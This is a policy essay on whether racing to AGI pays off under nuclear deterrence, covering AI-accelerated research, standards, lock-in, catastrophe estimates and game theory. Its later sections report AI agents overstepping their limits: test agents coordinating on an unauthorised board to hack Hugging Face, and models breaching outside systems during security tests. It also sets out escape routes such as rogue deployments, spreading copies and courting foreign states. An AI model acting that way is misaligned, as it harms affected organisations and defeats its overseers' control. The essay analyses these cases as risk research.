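A leader that uses its best AI to build the next one could turn a lead of months into a much longer one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into stages. More capable models do more research work, which increases the total research effort, which produces more capable models. Each round might take less time than the last. A leader could also keep its strongest models for its own researchers, so the follower would have only the models it has built or can rent.

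Suppose the leader is six months ahead and doubles its pace while the follower doesn't. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from six months of progress to eighteen. Even if the follower speeds up in the same way six months later, a six-month lead represents more progress than it used to. At ten times the old pace, it would equal five years of progress at the 2024 rate. Aschenbrenner's fear that a few months could decide everything is based on this kind of growth.

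*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models.

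Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks even a doubling understates the growth in research labour. Labour is only one input to progress, alongside compute, so it has to grow much faster than progress does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that if capabilities are advancing twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If research labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must have grown by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of around twelve times. Cotra notes that naively extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

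OpenAI's data also suggest an acceleration. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this loss for METR, using 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

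METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. But two indexes of what models can do show no matching break. Models with similar loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers.

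AI may have had little to do with the fall in loss. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The timing fits, and a one-off catch-up wouldn't keep compounding. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half.

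Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, so it may not carry over to messier work, such as thinking of a new training method. AI may do more to speed up experiments than to replace the people who think of them. If so, and if models do better when told what to look for, AI could help followers copy at least as much as it helps leaders invent.

So far, followers have kept up. The measured gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during 2026, while progress was accelerating according to data from METR and OpenAI. This is fairly weak evidence, because unreleased models could hide a widening gap. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow the process later. In that case the country with more chips would pull ahead, and export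 controls would matter more than they do now. The leader might then be years ahead in software, but its rival would still have nuclear weapons and would still be developing AI.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's best reason for wanting a long lead is that the leader can spend part of it on safety. The argument is stronger if AI does much of the research, because a three-month pause might then allow years' worth of safety work. It also supports hurrying now and slowing down later, since mistakes with today's weaker models are less likely to be fatal and the time saved would be available when the systems become dangerous.

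A country can use its lead in AI to pause development only if it knows that it is ahead. Suppose American officials believe they have a five-month lead but can't rule out that it is only two. They probably won't dare to pause for more than two months, and they may not pause at all if they think China has an unreleased model. They also have to protect the paused system from theft, since a stolen copy would end the lead immediately.

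A national lead is also shared by several competing companies. If the best American developer is five months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American developer, it would lose first place at home by stopping for three months. The companies would have to pause together, or the government would have to make them. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's concerns, companies could get around a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A company could therefore extend its lead during a nominal pause.

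The leader must also want to pause. A company earning billions from its newest model, or a president who has promised to stay ahead, will find reasons to delay, and the warning signs that would justify a pause are likely to be ambiguous. A leader will be more willing to pause if it believes that nuclear deterrence will survive. If it expects second place to mean subjugation, it will hardly give up even a month of its lead. But if it is going to lose the lead eventually anyway, and will still be safe from conquest when it does, it sacrifices much less by using some of that lead to pause.

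If the United States got ahead by cutting safety work, it would have to spend part of the pause doing the work it skipped. If China sped up in response, the United States might gain no lead at all. The pause would also make only the American system safer. China would still reach the same point a few months later, perhaps with none of the precautions, unless the United States had shared the results of its safety work and China had chosen to use them.

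## Setting the rules and values of AI as a reason to be first

Even if a country can't turn a short lead in AI into conquest, it might use the lead to make choices that outlast that lead. Its engineers could write technical standards that everyone else has to follow. Its companies could train the models that people in other countries consult every day, and its government could decide who gets the best chips and on what terms. This argument for racing doesn't depend on military superiority, so mutual nuclear vulnerability weakens it less than it weakens most others.

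Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the fullest version. It claims that the political systems in which people create the most advanced AI "will shape the rules and norms" for how everyone develops and uses it. Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects an ongoing contest over who builds the most capable models, who adopts them best at home, whose technology the rest of the world runs on, and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. It considers the capability of the models most important. (Anthropic sells some of the most capable models, and the tighter export controls it asks for would hold back its Chinese competitors.)

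### Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposed a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The September essay also calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage that Bauschard quotes. Amodei gives two reasons, neither of them about rules or values. The first is that Chinese projects would run risks of misalignment that American companies are working to prevent. The second is that if those projects avoided disaster, China could use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. That assumes military superiority, which China could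 not have over the United States if nuclear deterrence survives, though it might have it over a neighbour without nuclear weapons.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He says Amodei goes from "China is authoritarian and might lead" to "China could dominate democracies" without saying what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while Chinese systems run in more factories, schools and phones. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI might escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese state.

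Other critics have similar complaints. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the gains that China would supposedly make from reaching AGI first as "unspecified advantages". Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread what China can do. (The missile gap was a Soviet lead that American politicians warned of around 1960 and that turned out not to exist.)

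Anthropic's paper gives one specific example of the kind Bauschard asks for. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before the defenders had anything similar. This is a good reason to worry about a lead of even a few months, but it concerns hacking. The paper contains much less about how such a lead would become rules that other countries follow for years.

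An early lead in AI helps with some goals more than others. The leader might want markets and influence over technical standards, the spread of democratic rather than authoritarian practice, or the permanent lock-in of one set of values.

### Markets and standards

The American government treats AI exports as part of staying ahead. Under Secretary William Kimmitt said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership depends on being able to export AI to allies. He wanted the world's next AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". The department invited groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data, models, security and applications. Companies sent in 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion,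 Next Steps* (2026). By mid-November the department had chosen the first 33 packages, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

Washington also sets the terms on which other countries get chips. That month it agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".) It also moved to stop customers who are barred from buying certain chips from renting them in third countries, under a rule described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

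China's government, by contrast, said in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed blocs that would keep others from doing so. In July 2025 it published an action plan promising developing countries help with infrastructure and skills, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. These proposals appeal to governments that worry about American export controls.

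Neither country needs the world's best model to win customers this way, since many buyers may settle for one that is cheaper and good enough. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, described how Chinese developers cut running costs, for instance by using only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, American models are still a few months ahead, but the United States loses much of the market as Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. These data centres spread because they are cheap and customers can run the Chinese models on their own premises.

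China's main handicap is scale. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. If that is right, the United States could supply far more of the world than China can. But this advantage comes from chip factories, and finishing AGI six months sooner would add little to it. Buyers may also resist depending on either country. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to develop their own strengths in chips, energy or talent.

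### What happened with the internet

The internet's technical rules came out of a standards contest. Computer networks need a shared way to address data and split it into packets, and in the 1980s there were two main candidates. American researchers with Pentagon funding had developed TCP/IP, which the Pentagon's ARPANET switched to on 1 January 1983. The International Organization for Standardization developed a rival, OSI, with strong support from European governments and large computer and telephone companies. From 1990 even the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI.

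TCP/IP won anyway. It already worked, it came with a cheap and popular version of the Unix operating system, and each new network that joined made it more useful to the next. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995. Being early clearly helped, but TCP/IP's lead over usable OSI products was years long, and it was also cheaper and simpler. American companies then made fortunes on the internet, although the inventors had given the standard away.

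American values did not spread with the internet. Drexel (2026) recounts in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that the internet's designers favoured open protocols and resisted central control. China adopted the technology but censored it with the Great Firewall, which American companies helped build. It now sells its surveillance and censorship tools to other governments. So the United States could win the contest over AI standards outright and still see authoritarian governments use the technology as they like.

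### Spreading democratic or authoritarian practice

AI developers have more influence over what people read than the internet's designers do, which helps the race argument. A network protocol carries whatever people send, but a language model writes the answer itself. Drexel calls this a contest over encoded values. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan raises concerns about self-censorship in Chinese models, as The Wire China notes. If a student in Nairobi learns most of her history from a Chinese model, she may learn very little about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

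But her choice of model probably depends more on price and language than on which country reached AGI first. The values of an open-weight model are also fairly easy to change. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result. So a buyer can still start from a Chinese model without accepting Chinese censorship, and a government can add censorship to an American one.

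Surveillance is the more serious worry. Anthropic points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and that AI could remove this limit. It also says that Chinese exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent. But facial recognition and message monitoring don't require the most advanced models, so a one-year American lead wouldn't keep these tools from a dictator who wanted them. The American government could do more by offering poorer countries affordable alternatives and restricting what American companies sell to builders of surveillance systems.

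Safety practices may depend more on who leads. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy a responsible developer because they compete with it for staff and customers. He says this works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His account is reasonable evidence that leaders set norms within Silicon Valley, but weaker evidence that they influence China, since a Beijing laboratory loses few recruits to Anthropic.

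Governments can also shape rules without being far ahead. Drexel's example is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, four years after the American nuclear monopoly ended. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad. Drexel doubts that either the United States or China will get far enough ahead in AI to spread its values unchallenged for long, and thinks the United States should work out what it wants democratic AI to do.

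### Permanent lock-in

The largest gain from being first could be lock-in, where one set of values becomes permanent because the people or machines that hold it can prevent any later change. Earlier regimes couldn't do this reliably, because rulers died and their successors had different aims. An AI system could keep the same goals for centuries. If the first country to build superintelligence could lock in values for the whole world, almost any sacrifice to be first might seem justified.

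If nuclear deterrence survives, the first country to build AGI could not set the rules and values of AI for the whole world. China could not impose party rule on the United States, and the United States could not impose democracy on China, because neither could conquer the other. A rival that keeps its territory and weapons can keep its own political system and train its own AI. The likely result is that several systems coexist, each with influence over countries that lack nuclear protection. Some of these systems might be permanent at home.

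This reduces the value of being first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leader's values would shape 60 percent of the world's future and the follower's 40 percent. Coming first would then add 20 percentage points of influence, a fifth of what it would add if the winner took everything. Someone who cares greatly about the long-run future may still value those 20 points highly. But a loss of control could leave both countries with no influence.

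The leader might outgrow its rival without fighting it. Anthropic argues that more computing power produces better algorithms, and that these add up to a durable lead. If AGI raises the leader's growth rate to $g$ while the follower still grows at $h$, then after $t$ years the leader's economy has grown, relative to the follower's, by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)^{t}$$

If AGI raises the leader's growth to 30 percent a year while its rival grows at 3 percent, a one-year lead makes the leader's economy about 26 percent larger relative to its rival's. If the rival then gets AGI and also grows at 30 percent, the gap stays at 26 percent. That is worth having, but the United States already has a far larger economic lead over Russia and still can't dictate Russia's political system. For growth to determine whose values prevail, the leader would have to keep growing faster long after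 its rival had AGI, or grow so fast that a lead of a few months was enough.

Expansion into space could make such growth possible. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a country whose robots built factories and solar collectors in space could eventually command far more energy than everyone on Earth uses. A rival's nuclear weapons would still protect its homeland, but that homeland might become a tiny part of civilisation. A head start matters more the faster the factories copy themselves. A six-month lead makes the leader's industry about 1.4 times as large as the follower's if the factories double in number every year, and 64 times as large if they double every month.

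Nobody knows whether anything like monthly doubling is possible. A rival that saw it was being shut out of space could also threaten the leader's launch sites on Earth, which its missiles could reach, or demand a share while the leader was still vulnerable. Possible expansion into space is therefore a reason to negotiate early over how to divide it, as well as a possible reason to race.

### Who would hold the power at home

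A country that won this contest could still lose the values it meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to give a state a decisive advantage abroad would give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to survive. A race makes this worse because a hurried government will want secrecy and will leave the public out. Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies here, since an American president with machines that never refuse an order would depend less on the consent of officials and soldiers. Companies could also become too powerful. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", as The Daily Beast reported.

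Supporters of an American lead can reply that the danger depends on a country's institutions. The United States has independent courts, elections and several competing developers, while the Chinese Communist Party faces no comparable check. A recent case offers some evidence that American courts can still restrain the executive in a dispute over AI. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the American supply chain in early 2026, and a court then blocked a ban on government use of the company's technology, according to the Miami Herald.

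But that dispute was about government contracts, and neither side controlled anything close to superintelligence. Courts take months or years to act, and they can't review a programme they don't know about. The institutional reply is therefore strongest for a country that develops AGI openly, with several developers and time for Congress and the courts to respond, and much weaker for a secret national crash programme, even if that programme offers the best chance of being first.

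## The risks of accident and misalignment that remain

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening a government with the loss of its cities. That threat doesn't deter a misaligned AI system, which has no cities to lose. It also can't stop an engineer from connecting a test system to the internet by mistake, because the engineer isn't choosing to do it. And a few people who use an AI model to make a virus may expect that nobody will trace it to them, or may not care.

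Most of the risk of building AGI carelessly remains even if deterrence survives, but some of it changes. The best-known argument against racing helps identify which parts.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the race argument: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. But they argue that a race on those premises would be extremely dangerous. To win, a country would have to avoid war with its rivals, keep control of its own system, and preserve its own democracy.

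Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid a preventive Chinese attack on its project. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States has nobody to race against. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. China might hold back because it expected to win, but that requires a very close race, which leaves the United States no lead to use for safety work. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because if China can steal the results, racing gains the United States little, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

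A country that avoided war could still lose control of the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that the risk is much higher if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. Losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could overwhelm any army. A decisive advantage also requires a very fast jump in capability, so engineers would have very little time to check whether their control methods still worked.

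Even if the system stayed under control, it could end democracy at home, for example by making a coup far more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman compare the system to a soldier, who should refuse illegal orders. The system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, and a race leaves little time to work out what those principles should be.

### The same dangers without a decisive advantage

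If superintelligence brings no decisive advantage because nuclear deterrence survives, the danger of war falls more than the other risks, since a country that trusts its deterrent has little reason to attack. A mistaken fear could still start a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which is stronger. A race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over Taiwan, which could already lead to war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

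The danger of losing control also falls, but by less. The system would be weaker compared with the world's armies, and it might improve slowly enough for people to notice its faults. But the risk could still be high without a decisive advantage, even if it is much higher with one. Competition would still pull money and researchers away from safety.

Nuclear deterrence reduces the danger to democracy the least, because nuclear weapons protect a state from other states but don't protect people from their own government. They could even make a dictatorship more secure, since no foreign army would dare to remove it.

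### Risks that alignment would not remove

Two of Rendall's co-authors had already made a broader case against racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic if the event would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. They list five:

- A misaligned AGI takes power.
- People who control an obedient AGI use it to dominate the world.
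- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- People hand more and more decisions to obedient AI systems, because their competitors do, until they can't take them back.

Technical alignment work addresses only the risk of takeover by a misaligned AGI. If that were one of five independent risks, each with a 2 percent chance of happening (an invented figure), solving alignment completely would lower the chance that at least one happens from about 10 percent to about 8 percent.

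For most of this discussion, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the race argument's assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage, and some of the risks they list depend on it. World domination by an AGI's owners requires that advantage, while preventive war requires only a belief in it, which could be mistaken. The other three risks don't require anyone to defeat a nuclear deterrent. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also agree that coming second "loses much of its anticipated horror" without a decisive advantage.

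They give two main reasons why racing makes matters worse. First, many of the remedies are social, and there is a limit to how fast legislatures, treaty negotiations and public debate can move. Second, racing makes safety research less useful. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level the developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and testing shows how close the system is to it. But a test that finds danger only helps if the developer can stop, and a developer that races has largely given up that ability. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models.

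Supporters of racing can answer that researchers learn most from the most capable models, and that such models may soon do much of the safety research themselves, so slowing AI down would slow safety down too. This is a good point about alignment, since a month with a model that does the work of ten researchers may produce more progress than a year with a weaker one. But a developer in a race has a strong incentive to use that model to build its successor instead, and lawmaking and treaty negotiations would not speed up to match the research.

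### Too weak to disarm a rival, strong enough to escape

If deterrence survives, that might seem to rule out a loss of control as well. An AI that can't disarm Russia with the help of the American armed forces, intelligence agencies and budget should find Russia much harder to overpower alone, with no army and every government against it. So opponents of racing can't argue that AI is too weak to give the winner a decisive advantage but would be unstoppable if it escaped control.

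This objection works only against catastrophes in which an AI openly defeats the world's armed forces. Anyone who fears AI mainly for that reason has to give up either the fear or the assumption that nuclear deterrence survives. But an AI could escape human control without disarming anyone.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could hide by spreading copies of itself through the internet. People would then have to find every copy, much as an attacker has to find every submarine. The comparison somewhat overstates how hard the AI would be to find, because a large model needs racks of specialised chips, which use a lot of power and are easier to locate than a submarine. A government could shut down suspect data centres at home, but it would have much more trouble doing so in a country that refused to help.

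An AI might persuade such a country to protect it. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have "little to lose and a lot to gain", with a promise to help them dominate the world. If one of those governments had nuclear weapons, deterrence would make other countries hesitate to attack the data centres where the AI ran.

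Biological weapons are another route, and people could use them too. A new pathogen would spread whether or not anyone's missiles still worked, and the victims might not know whom to retaliate against. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement. Still, making a weapon takes laboratory skill and materials as well as knowledge. A pandemic also wouldn't put an AI in control, because the AI would need people to run its power stations until robots could. Biological weapons are therefore a more plausible route to mass death than to a takeover.

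The last risk comes from the use of AI in the nuclear forces themselves. A race gives commanders less time to decide in a crisis, which tempts them to rely on AI for warnings and advice. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, especially a weaker one that was losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision. An AI adviser could be faulty or misaligned, or an enemy could manipulate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that found worrying tendencies toward nuclear escalation in the language models of the time. Bad advice could start a nuclear war even while every submarine was safely hidden, and each side would then use its second-strike capability.

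There is already some evidence that escaping oversight takes less ability than defeating an army. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Nobody thinks these agents could have threatened a nuclear arsenal. Starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it going once people are looking for it, so the finding is evidence only that agents could take the first step of an escape.

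### The Hugging Face incident and METR's review

In July 2026 AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 separate agents found the board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Each set aside its own task to do so. Most of the agents OpenAI was testing never found the board. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, concluded that there are no good methods yet for understanding or overseeing what such large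 groups of agents are doing.

OpenAI had not anticipated this. On 18 August it said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic found one case from January only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two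 alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and all of them happened during tests of hacking ability, where break-ins are more likely than in ordinary use. They are better evidence about oversight, because two of the world's leading developers didn't notice in time to prevent their agents from attacking real organisations.

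The companies' own risk assessments are not much more reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their conclusion becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

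The October review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. METR had much greater access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

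### How far estimates of catastrophe differ

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. Months of debate between the two groups changed few minds. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording. Rendall and colleagues note that 40 percent of respondents in the same survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

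Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that when he was asked in September 2026 whether AI could kill everyone, he replied that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill us all. The estimates run from less than half a percent to nearly 100 percent.

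The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. A power-seeking system could emerge without taking over, and things could go very badly without human extinction. Anthropic's "low" refers to models that existed in July 2026, while Soares is talking about far more capable systems.

The rest is real disagreement, and there is no track record to settle it. People who expect alignment methods to carry over from today's models to much stronger ones give low risk estimates, while those who expect the methods to fail once a system can outwit its overseers give high ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there can't be decisive evidence until sufficiently capable systems exist. Until then, pessimists can see the Hugging Face attack as an early case of what they predicted, and optimists can see it as a fault that engineers found and are now fixing.

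The decision to race depends less on the total risk than on how much racing adds to it. Soares and a superforecaster might both say racing adds little, Soares because a somewhat slower project would fail too, and the superforecaster because the risk is very low either way. Speed matters most to people in between, who think developers can build AGI safely if they take the time.

### How much of the risk comes from speed

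The earlier example used made-up figures in which racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 7 percent. In that example, five percentage points come from building AGI at all and two from hurrying. Nobody knows the real proportions, but we can say roughly which risks come from each.

A patient developer can still build a system with a dangerous goal that nobody notices. Misuse remains possible as long as capable models exist, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a disaster from either misalignment or misuse could come long after the first AGI. Ordinary competition between companies is enough to cause a gradual transfer of decisions to machines, even without a race between countries.

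Haste adds to these risks by cutting the time for testing and moving staff off safety work. It also gives legislators, hospitals and vaccine makers less time to prepare, and it encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can spot mistakes. Anthropic's account of its own incidents includes a badly configured test environment, which is the sort of error people make in a hurry. It also includes a model that would do harm to complete a narrow task, a problem that would remain at half the pace unless someone used the extra time to fix it.

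Speed could also reduce some risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between the risk of a transition, which the world runs once, and the risk of staying in a dangerous condition, which accumulates every year. If AGI would end the danger of nuclear war, avoiding extra years of exposure would be a serious reason to hurry. But if mutual nuclear vulnerability outlasts AGI, most of that danger remains. The argument for speed is stronger for pandemics and disease, where AGI might bring protection sooner.

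A government that decides not to race removes only some of the risk added by rushing, because a rival's rushed system could escape control and endanger people in both countries.

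## When restraint becomes the better choice for both sides

A rushed AI system in either country could endanger both, so the United States and China might each prefer that neither race. Whether they could keep an agreement not to race depends on what each would do if it expected the other to hold back. Game theorists have two standard models of this kind of problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

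### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept silent than if they betrayed each other.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Building an arsenal costs 1, and a country with an arsenal can take 2 from a rival without one. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

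| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. So A builds either way, as does B, and each gets −1 when both could have had 0. Promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain the other will keep its own. An agreement can hold only if a country tempted to cheat expects a punishment that outweighs the gain.

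The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay in place, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. The post's example is two countries, each with a second-strike capability, deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. A country that strikes first suffers retaliation and gets −2, while its victim gets −5. If both strike, each destroys some of the other's weapons, and each gets −4.

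| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Here A does best by refraining if B refrains, and by striking if B strikes. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes that neither country can improve on by changing only its own choice. Neither country gains by breaking an agreement to refrain, so the agreement doesn't need punishment to enforce it. Each country must still trust the other to keep it, because a country that expects an attack would rather strike first.

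### How likely misalignment has to be

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the temptation to break out is overwhelming. In the post's model, that depends on the danger. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A country that wins with an aligned AI gets $W$, and one that loses to a rival's aligned AI gets $L$. The chance that the winner's AI is misaligned is $q$, and in that case both countries get $D$, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. (The prize for being first, earlier called $W$, is $W-L$ in this model.)

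| Payoff to one country | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | $0$ | $(1-q)L+qD$ |
| It builds | $(1-q)W+qD$ | $(1-q)\frac{W+L}{2}+qD$ |

Suppose a country knows that its rival will pause. Pausing too is better if $(1-q)W+qD$ is less than zero, which means

$$q > \frac{W}{W+|D|}$$

Above this threshold, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable. Katzke and Futerman also think the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

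If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that $W=1$ and $D=-9$, the threshold is 10 percent. At a 5 percent risk, a country that builds alone has an expected payoff of $0.95-0.45=0.5$, so it builds. At 20 percent, its expected payoff is $0.8-1.8=-1$, so it would rather pause.

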